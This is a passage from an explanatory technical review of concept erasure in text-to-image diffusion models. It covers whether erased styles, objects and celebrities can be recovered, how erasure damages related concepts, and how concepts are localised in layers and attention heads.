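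Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) make the same point with a character in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't have been trained on Sprigatito, a Pokémon that came out after the model, yet they could fine-tune it to draw the character.

Methods that don't change the model's weights depended much more on earlier exposure to art. Ren and colleagues compared their adapter with StyleAligned and StyleID, which copy the style of a reference picture as the model runs. The table gives average style scores for five artists.

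| Method | Changes the weights? | Art-free model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Yes | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| StyleAligned | No | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| StyleID | No | 0.11 | 0.29 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the adapter was trained on about 15 paintings per artist and the other two methods used one. But those two methods, which don't train the model, each did far better on the model that had been trained on art.

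Textual inversion followed the same pattern. Using the same Van Gogh paintings as for the adapter, Ren and colleagues found a word vector that produced his style in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they found none that did so in the art-free model. Pham and colleagues did recover erased artists' styles with such vectors, including Van Gogh's, for all seven erasure methods they tested. This difference is the best available reason to think that the erased models had kept Van Gogh's style.

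This evidence covers only one painter, and the researchers give example pictures without a success rate. The two models also differ in more than their exposure to art. The art-free model processes a new word vector with BERT, while Stable Diffusion uses CLIP and was trained on about 600 million images. The art-free model may therefore be harder to control with a single vector. Searching for vectors for ordinary objects that both models know could test this.

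### Is the picture still likely?

Rusanovsky and colleagues found that erased models can regenerate pictures of the target from fairly ordinary starting noise. They compared these results with the unmodified Stable Diffusion and with photographs of other things, but not with a model that had never learned the target. They define memory broadly, as the ability to generate a picture or concept, whether that ability comes from training on it or from generalisation. By this definition, a model that had never seen a church but could put one together from walls and windows would have a memory of churches.

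They did try to find out whether their procedure could reproduce anything at all. They cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and searched for starting noise that would regenerate the jumble. To measure how unusual the noise z was, they used its negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less likely noise:

NLL = (n/2) · ln(2π) + ‖z‖²/2, with n = 16,384

Typical random noise has a value of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The ordinary church needed noise with a value of 23,050, roughly two standard deviations below typical, while the jumble needed 23,890, roughly seven above. The model also regenerated the jumble poorly, with a squared error at least ten times the usual error for the erased concepts.

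The procedure can therefore distinguish between some pictures, but a shuffled church is much stranger than a photograph of an unfamiliar object, which still has ordinary edges, surfaces and lighting. Sprigatito would be a better test case for Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the model could regenerate it from equally likely noise, the results for churches would mostly measure how well the model can redraw any picture.

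A low negative log-likelihood (NLL) isn't always a good sign. All-zero noise has the lowest NLL possible, but the model generates a poor image from it. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore compare each NLL with that of typical noise instead of treating the lowest as the best.

### Filtered models are imperfect controls

Filtering the training data would give exactly the comparison needed if filters were accurate, but they miss some pictures of the target and remove many pictures of other things.

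In 2022, OpenAI described how it had trained classifiers to filter sexual and violent images from the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. It set them to catch as many of these images as possible, and they removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless. OpenAI preferred to remove too much because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget.

OpenAI tested its filters by training GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with and without them. The filtered version produced less explicit and violent content, but it also drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo". The unfiltered version also drew more men than women, but by a smaller margin. The filters cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by only 6%. OpenAI thinks the original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may also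 have been biased.

The company corrected this by giving more weight to the kinds of images that the filters had removed most often. It trained another classifier to estimate whether an image x came from the filtered or the unfiltered set, and multiplied the image's training loss by

weight = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Reweighting reduced the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" to about 1% and made the retrained model's pictures much more like the unfiltered model's. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company made its filters less selective for the next version, which also reduced the bias against generating women.

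Stable Diffusion 2.0 is harder to use as evidence because several things changed at once. Stability AI confirmed in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had filtered out adult content and made the filter less restrictive for version 2.1. Fortune (2022) reported that version 2.0 also had a new text encoder and was harder to use for pictures of celebrities and nudity. The filter clearly had some effect, but Gandikota and colleagues still found exposed body parts in the model's output.

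Users also noticed that artists' names no longer had their usual effect, and some suspected that Stability AI had removed those artists from the training data. The company denied this, according to The Decoder. A plausible explanation is that the new text encoder linked artists' names to their styles less well. In that case, the model could still have been able to paint in an artist's style even though the artist's name no longer reliably produced it.

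Creţu and colleagues came closer to a proper control by training filtered and unfiltered models with the same settings, initial weights and order of data. They tested the removal of pictures of children from training data, which child-safety organisations recommend as a protection against abuse imagery. As a harmless substitute for such imagery, they used pictures of a child wearing glasses. The best detector found only 94% of the pictures with children, so some remained in the filtered data. The filtered models generated the substitute less reliably than the unfiltered ones, but fine-tuning removed most of the difference. Filtering also had side effects, such as making the prompt "playground" less likely to produce a playground.

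### Can a model compose what it has never seen?

A model that was never trained on a concept may still be able to draw it by combining things it has learned. The more easily it can do this, the weaker the evidence from recovery that the concept was never removed. A model that has learned to draw horses and stripes might produce a passable zebra, but no combination of ordinary features is likely to give an exact likeness of a particular stranger.

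Creţu and colleagues see a serious risk that a model that has learned both parts of a forbidden combination may compose them, even if pictures of the combination were filtered out of its training data. Their experiment doesn't show how well a model can compose something entirely new, because some pictures of children had got past the filter. In an earlier experiment that they describe, OpenAI's researchers trained GLIDE without pictures of people and could not get it to draw people. Evidently, either the rest of the data didn't contain suitable parts or the prompts didn't combine them.

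The art-free model may have taken some of the colours and shapes of a style from photographs, although it still needed example paintings to put them together. Ren and colleagues used an approximate method to estimate which training images had most influenced a generated picture. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top images were ordinary photographs. For one in Picasso's style, the top five were all paintings from the small set of examples.

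Word vectors learned by textual inversion reproduced Spider-Man 2099 and Gwen Stacy badly, even though their costumes resemble those of characters that Stable Diffusion draws well. Word vectors may therefore be less able to combine familiar parts into a new character than the objection suggests. A short written description might do better, but the controls described here don't test that.

### Which recoveries count as evidence?

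Recovering an erased concept is stronger evidence that it was never removed when the attack supplies less information about the concept and when the concept is harder to compose from others.

| How the target returned | What the tester supplied | Evidence of retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on other subjects | Nothing that shows the target | Strong, especially for a particular face |
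| Extra random noise, with the target's name in the prompt | The name, and a choice of the best picture from several attempts | Strong if the target appears much more often than in a never-trained model |
| A prompt search | At most about 1,000 bits for 64 tokens | Fairly strong, but weaker for things that are easy to describe |
| A learned word vector | 768 numbers fitted to pictures | Moderate, with support from small controls |
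| Starting noise computed from a picture, or a half-finished picture | Much of the picture's content | Ambiguous |
| A direction from the original model's activity | Information about the target from the original model | Ambiguous |
| Fine-tuning on the target | The target itself | Ambiguous unless the relearning cost is well below 1 |

The clearest case is an experiment by Suriyakumar and colleagues, in which models regained the ability to generate erased celebrities after training on pictures of ten other people. Those pictures can't have taught the models what the erased celebrities look like, so the information must have survived the erasure.

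The evidence is less clear for gradient ascent and STEREO, which resisted most attacks but also damaged other abilities. To find out whether the edited models had lost the target or had only become hard to steer, someone would need to compare them with a model that never learned it.

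## What happens to related concepts when one is erased?

Erasing a concept usually damages similar concepts, and often also leaves versions of the erased concept intact. In one set of tests, models edited to stop drawing cups drew wine glasses about half as often as before, while models edited to stop drawing vehicles still drew cars.

### Too wide and too narrow

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a benchmark called SEE to measure both errors. They took 79 everyday objects from the COCO collection and grouped them into 11 categories, such as vehicles, food and furniture. A prompt can give an object a size, a colour and a material. Each of these has three options or can be left out, so the number of prompts per object is

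(3 + 1) · (3 + 1) · (3 + 1) = 64

This makes 5,056 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car". If the target is "car", every red or wooden car should disappear too, and the other 78 objects should stay the same.

The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four pictures per prompt, or 20,224 per model. One of the methods, SPM, attaches a small adapter to the model for each erased concept. The researchers then used CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures to check whether the object was there. The table gives CLIP's results, and those from the other three models were largely similar.

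| Method | Target and its variants | Everything that should stay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |

Models still drew the erased concept mainly when prompts added attributes to it. In one example, all the methods erased "bird", but the models still drew a "red bird". Erasure damaged closely related concepts the most. After erasing "blue couch", the models could no longer draw a blue chair. Four of the methods cut accuracy for "cup" to 8–10%, but they also cut accuracy for "wine glass" from 91% to 41–47%.

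The right-hand column probably overstates the general damage. Most of the objects it covers are unrelated to the target, and Lu and colleagues found much smaller losses on unrelated concepts with UCE, RECE and ESD-x. SEE's prompts with several attributes may be easier to disrupt, and some of its targets also contained attributes. After "large bed" was erased, for example, the models had trouble drawing a red clock. The comparison between near and distant objects is more reliable than the overall level of damage, and Saha and colleagues saw similar side effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1.

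After the whole category "vehicle" was erased, prompts for particular vehicles still worked 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 96% in the unmodified model. In seven of the 11 categories erased, prompts for members of the category still worked more than 80% of the time under all six methods. Even for kitchen and indoor objects, the two categories where erasure worked best, these prompts still worked 57% to 66% of the time.

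A developer who wanted to remove all weapons couldn't rely on erasing the word "weapon", because the methods act on particular prompts or word vectors, and "car", for example, has a different vector from "vehicle". Erasing "cup" harmed wine glasses, which aren't cups, far more than erasing "vehicle" harmed cars, which are vehicles. The damage seems to depend more on how closely a thing resembles the erased concept than on which category it belongs to.

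One remedy is to erase every variant of the target by name. Saha and colleagues found that erasing all 63 variants of an object one after another removed the object more completely than erasing them all at once. But this comparison didn't measure damage to everything else, which could be greater after 63 separate edits.

The third side effect is that adjectives are applied to the wrong object more often. Someone who erases "bench" and then asks for a wooden bench and a bird may get a wooden bird. The unmodified model already made this kind of error in 35% of pictures, and the edits raised the rate to between 52% (UCE) and 61% (SPM). Words for size moved most often. Attention maps for the wooden bird show that the influence of "wooden" had shifted from the bench to the bird. A test that only checks whether the picture contains a bird would miss this error.

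### A map of the damage

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) measured how erasing one concept affects each of a set of others. Its test set, NetFive, has 25 concepts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The concepts are five each of dog breeds, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and pieces of equipment.

The researchers chose the members of each group by how often an image classifier confused them with each other. For 500 generated pictures of English springers, for example, the classifier's top ten guesses included "Clumber spaniel" 315 times and "Border collie" only 39 times.

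They then erased one concept at a time by training the model to treat its prompt like an empty one, and generated 500 pictures of each of the 25 concepts. The damage that erasing concept e does to concept j is

Δ(e, j) = G₀(j) − G_e(j)

G₀(j) is the share of the original model's pictures of j for which the classifier's top five guesses include j, and G_e(j) is the same share after concept e is erased. Calculating G_e(j) for every pair of e and j gives a table with a row for each erased concept and a column for each concept the erasure might damage.

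The strong effects were limited to the erased concept and those closely related to it. Erasing English springers reduced their own score to zero and clearly lowered the scores of the other four dog breeds, while the scores of most vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment hardly changed. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity had little effect on nearly all of the 25 concepts.

The damage was also asymmetric, because erasing concept A harmed concept B by a different amount than erasing B harmed A. A symmetric measure of similarity, such as the overlap between two word vectors, therefore can't predict the damage on its own.

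Bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) and oboes were exceptions to the local pattern. Their scores dropped whichever concept the researchers erased, related or not. The original model had also drawn these two least reliably, scoring roughly 60% to 80% on them and close to 100% on most others. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the concepts that dropped this way were bell cotes and projectors.

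Part of this fragility may come from the measure. A picture that the classifier recognises easily can get somewhat worse and still count, but one that only just passes can't. However, SEE's results suggest that abilities that are weak to begin with are also easier to destroy, both on purpose and by accident. Saha and colleagues list forks, beds and toasters as the easiest objects to erase and cars, couches and teddy bears as the hardest. The unmodified model scored only about 38% on the easy objects and over 95% on the hard ones. RECE left about 35% of the original score for the easy objects and over 70% for the hard ones, though comparing only the extremes exaggerates the gap.

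NetFive probably understates the damage within a group, because it counts an image as correct if the concept is among the classifier's five best guesses. If erasure made a model draw some other spaniel instead of a Clumber spaniel, the image might still pass. Bui and colleagues chose this rule because classifiers easily mix up similar breeds. For cassette players, the unmodified model scored 96.6% by this rule but only 5.4% when the first guess had to be right.

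### Are artists harder to separate than objects?

*Erasing More Than Intended?* presents EraseBench, which covers more than 100 concepts and several kinds of relation. Its researchers erased "cat" and checked tigers and cheetahs. They also erased Van Gogh and checked painters with a similar style, such as Cézanne. For familiar pairs, such as sun and moon, they erased one and checked the other. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the concepts that should have survived. The last column shows how often it still recognised the erased objects.

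| Method | Similar objects | Similar artists | Other half of a pair | Erased objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% | 15.6% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% | 24.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% | 8.7% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% | 8.1% |

Accuracy fell more on similar artists than on similar objects under every method. Receler kept 77% of the original accuracy on similar objects but only 33% on similar artists, and AdvUnlearn kept 76% and 40%. One possible reason is that the chosen painters are more alike than cats and tigers are. CLIP's lower score on artists for the unmodified model suggests that it is also worse at recognising them.

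UCE appears to do almost no harm here, but it left the erased object in 42% of pictures. It also did some damage that recognition tests don't detect. After UCE erased "cat", an automatic score for freedom from visual flaws fell from 87.7 to 72.4 on related concepts. Eleven people who compared pairs of pictures also judged the unmodified model's pictures of related concepts to be better and less distorted than UCE's.

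*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) has the best comparison for characters and celebrities. It reports the FID between pictures of kept concepts before and after an erasure, where a lower number means less change. Some of these results come from earlier work. The table shows the average for each group.

| Method | Three other characters after erasing Snoopy | Four other artists after erasing Van Gogh | Four other celebrities after erasing Bruce Lee |
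|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | 37 | 88 | 48 |
| SPM | 31 | 54 | 18 |
| MACE | 104 | 74 | 72 |

Artists again changed most under concept ablation and SPM, while characters changed most under MACE. FID also depends on how varied the pictures are, so comparisons across columns are rough. Each column also covers only one erased concept.

Celebrities seem to be the easiest concepts to separate. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided 200 celebrities into a group to erase and a group to keep, then applied SPEED, which calculates its edit directly, as UCE does. Afterwards, a face classifier recognised the kept celebrities in 89% of pictures, compared with 93% before, and the erased ones in 24%. In a separate test that tried a range of replacement concepts on 100 artists, 100 celebrities and 100 objects, the celebrities were erased most reliably.

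### Sending the target to a close relative

Many erasure methods replace the target concept with something generic, such as an empty prompt. Bui and colleagues tested whether a better replacement would spare related concepts. They erased one concept from each NetFive group, trying seven replacements: a synonym, two close relatives, a broader category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt.

Replacing the target with a synonym did the least damage to related concepts but barely erased the target. Unrelated replacements did about as much damage as the empty prompt. A broader category, such as "dog" for English springers, still harmed the other breeds and erased the target slightly less well. Apart from synonyms, the replacements that best preserved related concepts were close relatives of the target, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck.

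Concept ablation usually replaces the target with a broader category, but this can fail to protect related concepts. EraseBench tried replacing Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" and found that this didn't reliably protect similar painters.

Bui and colleagues then automated the choice in a method called AGE. For a target c, it looks for a replacement r while it trains the weights θ:

min over θ, max over r: ‖ε_θ(c) − ε_θ₀(r)‖² + λ · ‖ε_θ(r) − ε_θ₀(r)‖²

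ε_θ(c) is the edited model's noise prediction with prompt c, and θ₀ are the original weights. The search over r makes both terms as large as possible. The first term is small for synonyms of the target, so the search avoids them. The second is large for whichever concept the edit disturbs most, which the map of damage suggests will be one closely related to the target. Training then reduces both terms, which maps the target to r and keeps r intact. The replacement r can be a mixture of several concepts, drawn from the 100 closest to the target.

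In the main test on objects, the researchers erased five ImageNet classes at once and measured accuracy on five others they wanted to keep. The original model scored 78.0% on those five. AGE scored 73.6%, compared with 47.4% for MACE, 44.2% for concept ablation, 41.2% for ESD and 23.4% for UCE. All five methods erased the targets in more than 95% of pictures. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AGE's lead was smaller. It scored 62.5%, compared with 53.5% for ESD and 81.7% for the original model.

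These are large improvements, but the test uses the same ten dissimilar classes as the early tests of ESD and UCE, so it mainly shows less damage to unrelated concepts. The evidence that closely related concepts are also damaged less comes mainly from the earlier experiment, in which the researchers chose the replacements by hand.

Bui and colleagues evaluated AGE with ordinary prompts. AGE may make the erased concept easier to recover, since a model that generates another spaniel when prompted for an "English springer" still produces most of an English springer's visual features.

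Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by erasing ten concepts with five types of replacement and changing nothing else. Replacements that overlapped with the target erased it poorly but did little damage, while distant ones erased it well but did the most damage. The best compromise was a sibling, a concept from the same category that lacks the target's defining features.

The SELECT method uses a language model to generate sibling concepts for the target. It discards those that evoke the same associations as the target and ranks higher those that fit naturally into the same sentences.

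When SPEED replaced nine concepts with a fixed general word such as "sky", they still appeared in 35.6% of pictures on average. SELECT reduced this to 0.5%, and for cats the rate fell from 92% to zero. Accuracy on neighbouring concepts rose only from 91.6% to 92.5%, so in this test using siblings as replacements mostly improved the erasure, with little benefit to the neighbours.

### Protecting a list of neighbours

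Developers can also give the erasure method a list of concepts to keep. EraseBench tested this by erasing "cat" while listing tigers, panthers and other similar animals. Images of these animals improved, although they still had more flaws than before the erasure. But as the list grew, the model gradually began generating cats again. Listing unrelated things such as houses and boats did not prevent the flaws.

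Lu and colleagues found a similar trade-off between preserving unrelated concepts and resisting recovery, but here the erased concept returned under ordinary prompts. Tigers and cats share many visual features, so preserving everything about tigers also preserves some features of cats.

Upman and colleagues try to separate the shared part from the rest with a method called CARE, from July 2026. It builds on an earlier method, AdaVD, which leaves the weights alone and changes the value vectors in cross-attention while the model runs. If t is the target's value vector and v is the value vector of a word in the prompt, AdaVD subtracts the part of v that points along t:

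v_new = v − δ · (t·v / t·t) · t

The factor δ is close to zero unless v resembles t. Since t also contains features that Snoopy shares with other cartoon characters, for example, CARE replaces it with a direction d:

d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ · t

The rows of B are the value vectors of the M concepts to keep, where M is six by default. Multiplying by the inverse matrix shrinks the parts of t in directions these concepts share. With a very large γ, CARE becomes the same as AdaVD. As γ approaches zero, d keeps only the part of t that is perpendicular to all the kept vectors. In that limit, the edit leaves any combination of the kept vectors unchanged, but this isn't guaranteed for other vectors.

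The table shows the results of erasing Snoopy. The first column gives the CLIP score for Snoopy, which was 28.5 before erasure. The other columns give FIDs for concepts that should stay the same. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Snoopy | Mickey Mouse | SpongeBob | Pikachu | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 20.8 | 118.0 | 111.9 | 82.0 | 43.3 |
| AdaVD | 20.3 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
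| CARE | 19.4 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 |

AdaVD had already achieved most of the improvement over MACE, and CARE added a little more. However, in the paper's appendix, the CLIP scores for the kept characters are worse with CARE than with AdaVD. With CARE, Mickey's score fell from 26.5 to 23.9, SpongeBob's from 27.3 to 22.7 and Pikachu's from 27.4 to 25.9, whereas AdaVD left all three almost unchanged. SpongeBob's score fell about half as much as that of Snoopy, the character being erased.

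It is hard to see how the pictures could stay so close to the originals by FID yet match the character's name so much less well. Oddly, SpongeBob's score stayed at 27.2 when the researchers erased Snoopy and Mickey together. Until someone explains these numbers, CARE's advantage over AdaVD on characters is uncertain. CARE also erased Mickey less well in the joint test, with a CLIP score of 22.6 against AdaVD's 19.9.

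The choice of concepts to keep mattered in the same way as in EraseBench. Erasing Bruce Lee while protecting concepts related to him lowered his CLIP score only to 22.9, compared with 17.2 when the protected concepts were not close matches. Pictures of Tom Cruise, which should have stayed the same, also changed more. So CARE works best when its list of concepts to keep leaves out the closest neighbours, which are most at risk.

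Upman and colleagues report no recovery tests. CARE is suppression by design, because it leaves the weights unchanged and users can skip the extra step, as with IRECE.

SELECT also protects neighbours. Its list of concepts to keep includes the siblings it didn't choose as replacements. A language model suggested both these siblings and the neighbours on which the researchers tested SELECT. If the two lists overlap, the scores are weaker evidence of how SELECT affects unlisted neighbours. Zhang and colleagues mention another method, NLCE, which protects neighbours by keeping the erasure local.

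### Covering more of the target without spreading further

SEE showed that erasing one wording leaves others working. The obvious answer is to erase many wordings, but that can widen the damage. *Beyond Text Prompts*, from April 2026, describes a method called TICoE that is meant to avoid this. GPT-5 first writes several dozen descriptions of the target, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for "church". At each training step, the method mixes their encoded versions e_i at random:

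e = Σ w_i · e_i, where every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1

These conditions keep the mixture among the descriptions, so the mixture should still mean something like "church". TICoE also adds features from generated pictures of the target at several scales, which should help distinguish the target from things with a similar shape. It then trains the model with ESD's formula.

The researchers erased guns and checked the effect on phones, cameras and umbrellas, then erased tench and checked the effect on dolphins, whales and goldfish. The table shows the most affected neighbour from each group and how often UnlearnDiffAtk, the prompt search described earlier, brought guns back. Co-Erasing is an older method that also uses pictures of the target.

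| Method | Cameras after erasing guns | Goldfish after erasing tench | Guns under UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 98.2% | – |
| ESD | 68.3% | 75.9% | 20% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 59.6% | 36% |
| SPM | 86.4% | 74.1% | 60% |
| Co-Erasing | 39.7% | 48.2% | 10% |
| TICoE | 92.1% | 96.3% | 2% |

TICoE comes close to the unmodified model on all six neighbours and also resists the attack best. When the researchers gave the older methods the same bank of descriptions, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against UCE fell from 36% to 20%, but UCE's preservation score also fell, from 87.3% to 39.7%. SPM showed the same pattern. Covering more of the target made these methods damage other concepts more, while TICoE kept its preservation score of 92.1%.

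That score depends on the settings. Using 100 pictures of guns instead of 200 lowered it to 74.6%, and halving the weight of the picture features lowered it to 71.4%. The default settings gave the best result in every such comparison, but the researchers compared settings on the same task for which they report results. Someone who erases a different concept, without a list of neighbours to tune on, might do considerably worse. The neighbours of "gun" also include no other weapons, such as swords or bows, so the results don't show whether TICoE can separate guns from those.

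The evidence that erased concepts stay erased is better for TICoE than for AGE or CARE. A second attack, P4D, succeeded 4% of the time against TICoE, compared with 47% against ESD. But both attacks search for prompts, and resistance to them doesn't reliably carry over to attacks that use learned word vectors or further training.

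## Are concepts stored in separate parts of the network?

Image models don't appear to store each concept in a separate part of the network. Researchers have found small groups of layers that control whether a style or character appears, and add-on tools can pick out activity associated with one concept. Neither result shows that the concept is stored only there, and similar concepts still overlap.

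Concepts could be separate in several senses. They might depend on different layers or weights, so that a developer could change those for one concept and leave the others alone. They might share layers but correspond to different directions in the network's activity. Or the denoiser might store them all together, with only the connections from words to images being separate. A model could pass an ordinary erasure test in any of these cases, but blocking a connection would suppress the concept without removing it.

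### Layers that control a style or an object

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) looked for the cross-attention layers that add a concept to the image. They gave most layers the full prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and gave a few adjacent layers a neutral prompt that mentions only a painting. If the style disappears, those few layers control it. They tried every position in the denoiser and kept the smallest group of layers that made the style disappear when given the neutral prompt.

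In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 16 cross-attention layers, a pair starting at layer 8 controlled style, and a pair starting at layer 6 controlled objects and facts, such as who the British monarch is. In the larger Stable Diffusion XL, which has 70 of these layers, three controlled style and a different five controlled objects. Five people compared pictures made with and without the swap, and confirmed in 93% of cases that the intended feature had changed.

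The DeepFloyd model was an exception to this pattern because its control layers varied with the prompt. "The British monarch" depended on layers starting at 6, and "the President of the United States" depended on layers starting at 12.

Basu and colleagues then edited only the controlling layers, using a least-squares formula much like UCE's. This removed styles and altered trademarked characters in the Stable Diffusion models, and it worked better than editing all the layers. It failed in DeepFloyd, where T5 spreads information about the target over more words than the edit covers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they could also remove a style by switching off 50 to 100 of 1,280 neurons in the controlling layers. Image quality fell as they switched off more neurons, which they attribute to the same neurons also carrying other visual features.

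The layers through which a prompt controls a concept are not necessarily the only ones that store it. The same paper used causal tracing, which garbles the prompt and then restores the original activity in one layer at a time, to see which layers can bring the concept back. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, many layers throughout the denoiser could do this on their own. In Stable Diffusion XL about 5% of layers could, and in DeepFloyd none had a strong effect. So a style can depend on the prompt reaching two or three layers even though much of the network helps to produce it. Swapping the prompt shows where the word takes effect, but it doesn't change the weights and can't show what the other layers contain. Some erased models can still generate the target from suitable starting noise with an empty prompt, which also suggests that storing a concept is separate from controlling it through the prompt.

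Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, extended the search to three newer models, Flux, SANA and PixArt-α. These consist of a stack of similar blocks: 57 in Flux, 28 in PixArt-α and 10 in SANA. For each block, the researchers measured how much a word adds to each position in the picture:

contribution = ‖Σ_h a_h · v_h · W_h‖

The sum runs over the block's attention heads h, where a_h is the position's attention to the word, v_h is the word's value vector and W_h is the head's output matrix. The researchers ranked the blocks by this number, then sent a neutral prompt to the top ones to check that the concept disappeared.

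The results differed between models and between concepts. SANA concentrated most concepts in a few blocks, while PixArt-α spread them more widely. In Flux, copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities depended on fewer blocks than animals did. In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from four blocks removed the styles of about 80% of the artists, but removing Picasso's style took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve.

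The ranking is useful but inexact. When the researchers tried every run of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α, the best run weakened styles slightly more than the six blocks with the highest contributions. Average similarity to the artist's style fell from 0.848 to 0.767 with the best run and to 0.778 with the ranked blocks.

Zarei and colleagues tested whether this helps with erasure, though only in PixArt-α. They applied the training from concept ablation to just five of the model's 28 blocks and erased 30 artists' styles, one at a time. This removed the styles about as well as training the whole model did, preserved related styles better, and used roughly 30% less memory during training. These results come from ordinary prompts, so they don't show whether the other 23 blocks could still help produce an erased style. Van Gogh's style, for example, reaches the picture through about twelve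 blocks, so editing five of them may work by cancelling what the others add.

### Smaller parts: attention heads

An attention head is a much smaller unit than a layer. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) scored all 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 34 broad categories, such as animals, materials and geometric patterns. As the model generated 2,100 pictures, they checked at every step which category's words drew the most attention from each head, and added a point to that head's score for that category.

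To test the scores, the researchers reversed the effect of one head after another by multiplying its attention to the prompt's words by −2. In a picture of a copper object, the look of copper disappeared after they reversed the 11 heads with the highest scores for materials. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads, it remained until they had reversed 71. Adjusting the heads also helped the model interpret ambiguous words like "lavender", which can be a plant or a colour. The model misread such words in 63% of test pictures, and boosting the heads for the intended category while weakening the others reduced this to 16%.

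The heads therefore have different but broad functions. A head that responds to materials probably helps with copper, wood and glass, so disabling it would be a poor way to erase copper. Park and colleagues did not look for heads devoted to a single artist or character.

### Why concepts share the same numbers

At a given layer, the activity for one position in the picture is a list of numbers, and a concept can correspond to a direction in the space of these lists. A list of 1,280 numbers, a common size in Stable Diffusion, allows at most 1,280 directions at right angles to one another. If a model can draw many more things than that, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

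It works because each picture contains only a few things, and because it is easy to find directions that overlap only slightly. Two random directions in a space with n dimensions have a cosine of around 1/√n, or about 0.03 for 1,280 dimensions. A cosine of 0 means the directions are at right angles, and 1 means they are the same. As a side effect, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) points out.

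Related concepts also overlap because they share features. Horses and donkeys both have hooves, manes and long faces, and a model that reuses what it has learned about one to draw the other will give them similar directions. A better tool might separate concepts that overlap only because the network has limited space, but it may not help with shared features, because the model needs them to draw both animals.

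### A worked example

Suppose an erasure has to redirect "horse" by changing one linear map, such as a matrix that turns word vectors into values. Let c be the vector for "horse", scaled to length 1, and let d be the desired change in its output. The smallest update to the matrix, measured by the sum of the squared changes, is

ΔW = d·cᵀ

This works because ΔW·c = d·(cᵀc) = d. It is the same as UCE's edit with nothing on the list of concepts to keep and no penalty on large changes. Another word vector n of length 1 then shifts by

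ΔW·n = d·(cᵀn)

where cᵀn is the cosine between the two vectors. If "donkey" has a cosine of 0.8 with "horse", its output moves by 80% of d. If "teapot" has a cosine of 0.1, it moves by 10%.

Now suppose the developer insists that "donkey" must not move at all. The update has to ignore everything that "horse" has in common with "donkey" and act only on the remainder, c − 0.8n, which has a length of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. The smallest update that still moves "horse" by the full d is

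ΔW = d·uᵀ, with u = (c − 0.8n) / 0.36

The length of u is 0.6/0.36, or about 1.67, so the update is 1.67 times as large as before. A word with cosine p to "horse" and q to "donkey" now shifts by (p − 0.8q)/0.36 times d. The table applies this formula to invented cosines.

| Word | Cosine with "horse" | Cosine with "donkey" | Shift without protection | Shift with "donkey" protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
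| horse | 1.0 | 0.8 | 100% | 100% |
| donkey | 0.8 | 1.0 | 80% | 0% |
| steed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% | 44% |
| cart | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10% | −39% |
| teapot | 0.1 | 0.0 | 10% | 28% |

Protecting "donkey" shifts the damage to other words. "Teapot" moves almost three times as far as before, and "cart", which is more closely related to donkeys than to horses, moves considerably in the opposite direction. Some words move less than before, but the typical shift across all possible directions grows by the same factor of 1.67.

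The geometry also explains why paraphrases survive. "Steed" should be erased along with "horse", while "donkey" should be kept, but both have a cosine of 0.8 with "horse", so the simple edit redirects each by 80%. The remaining 20% of the old output for "steed" may be enough to produce a horse. Protecting "donkey" makes this worse, because the edit then redirects "steed" by only 44%. EraseBench reports a similar effect, in which cats gradually returned as more and more similar animals were protected.

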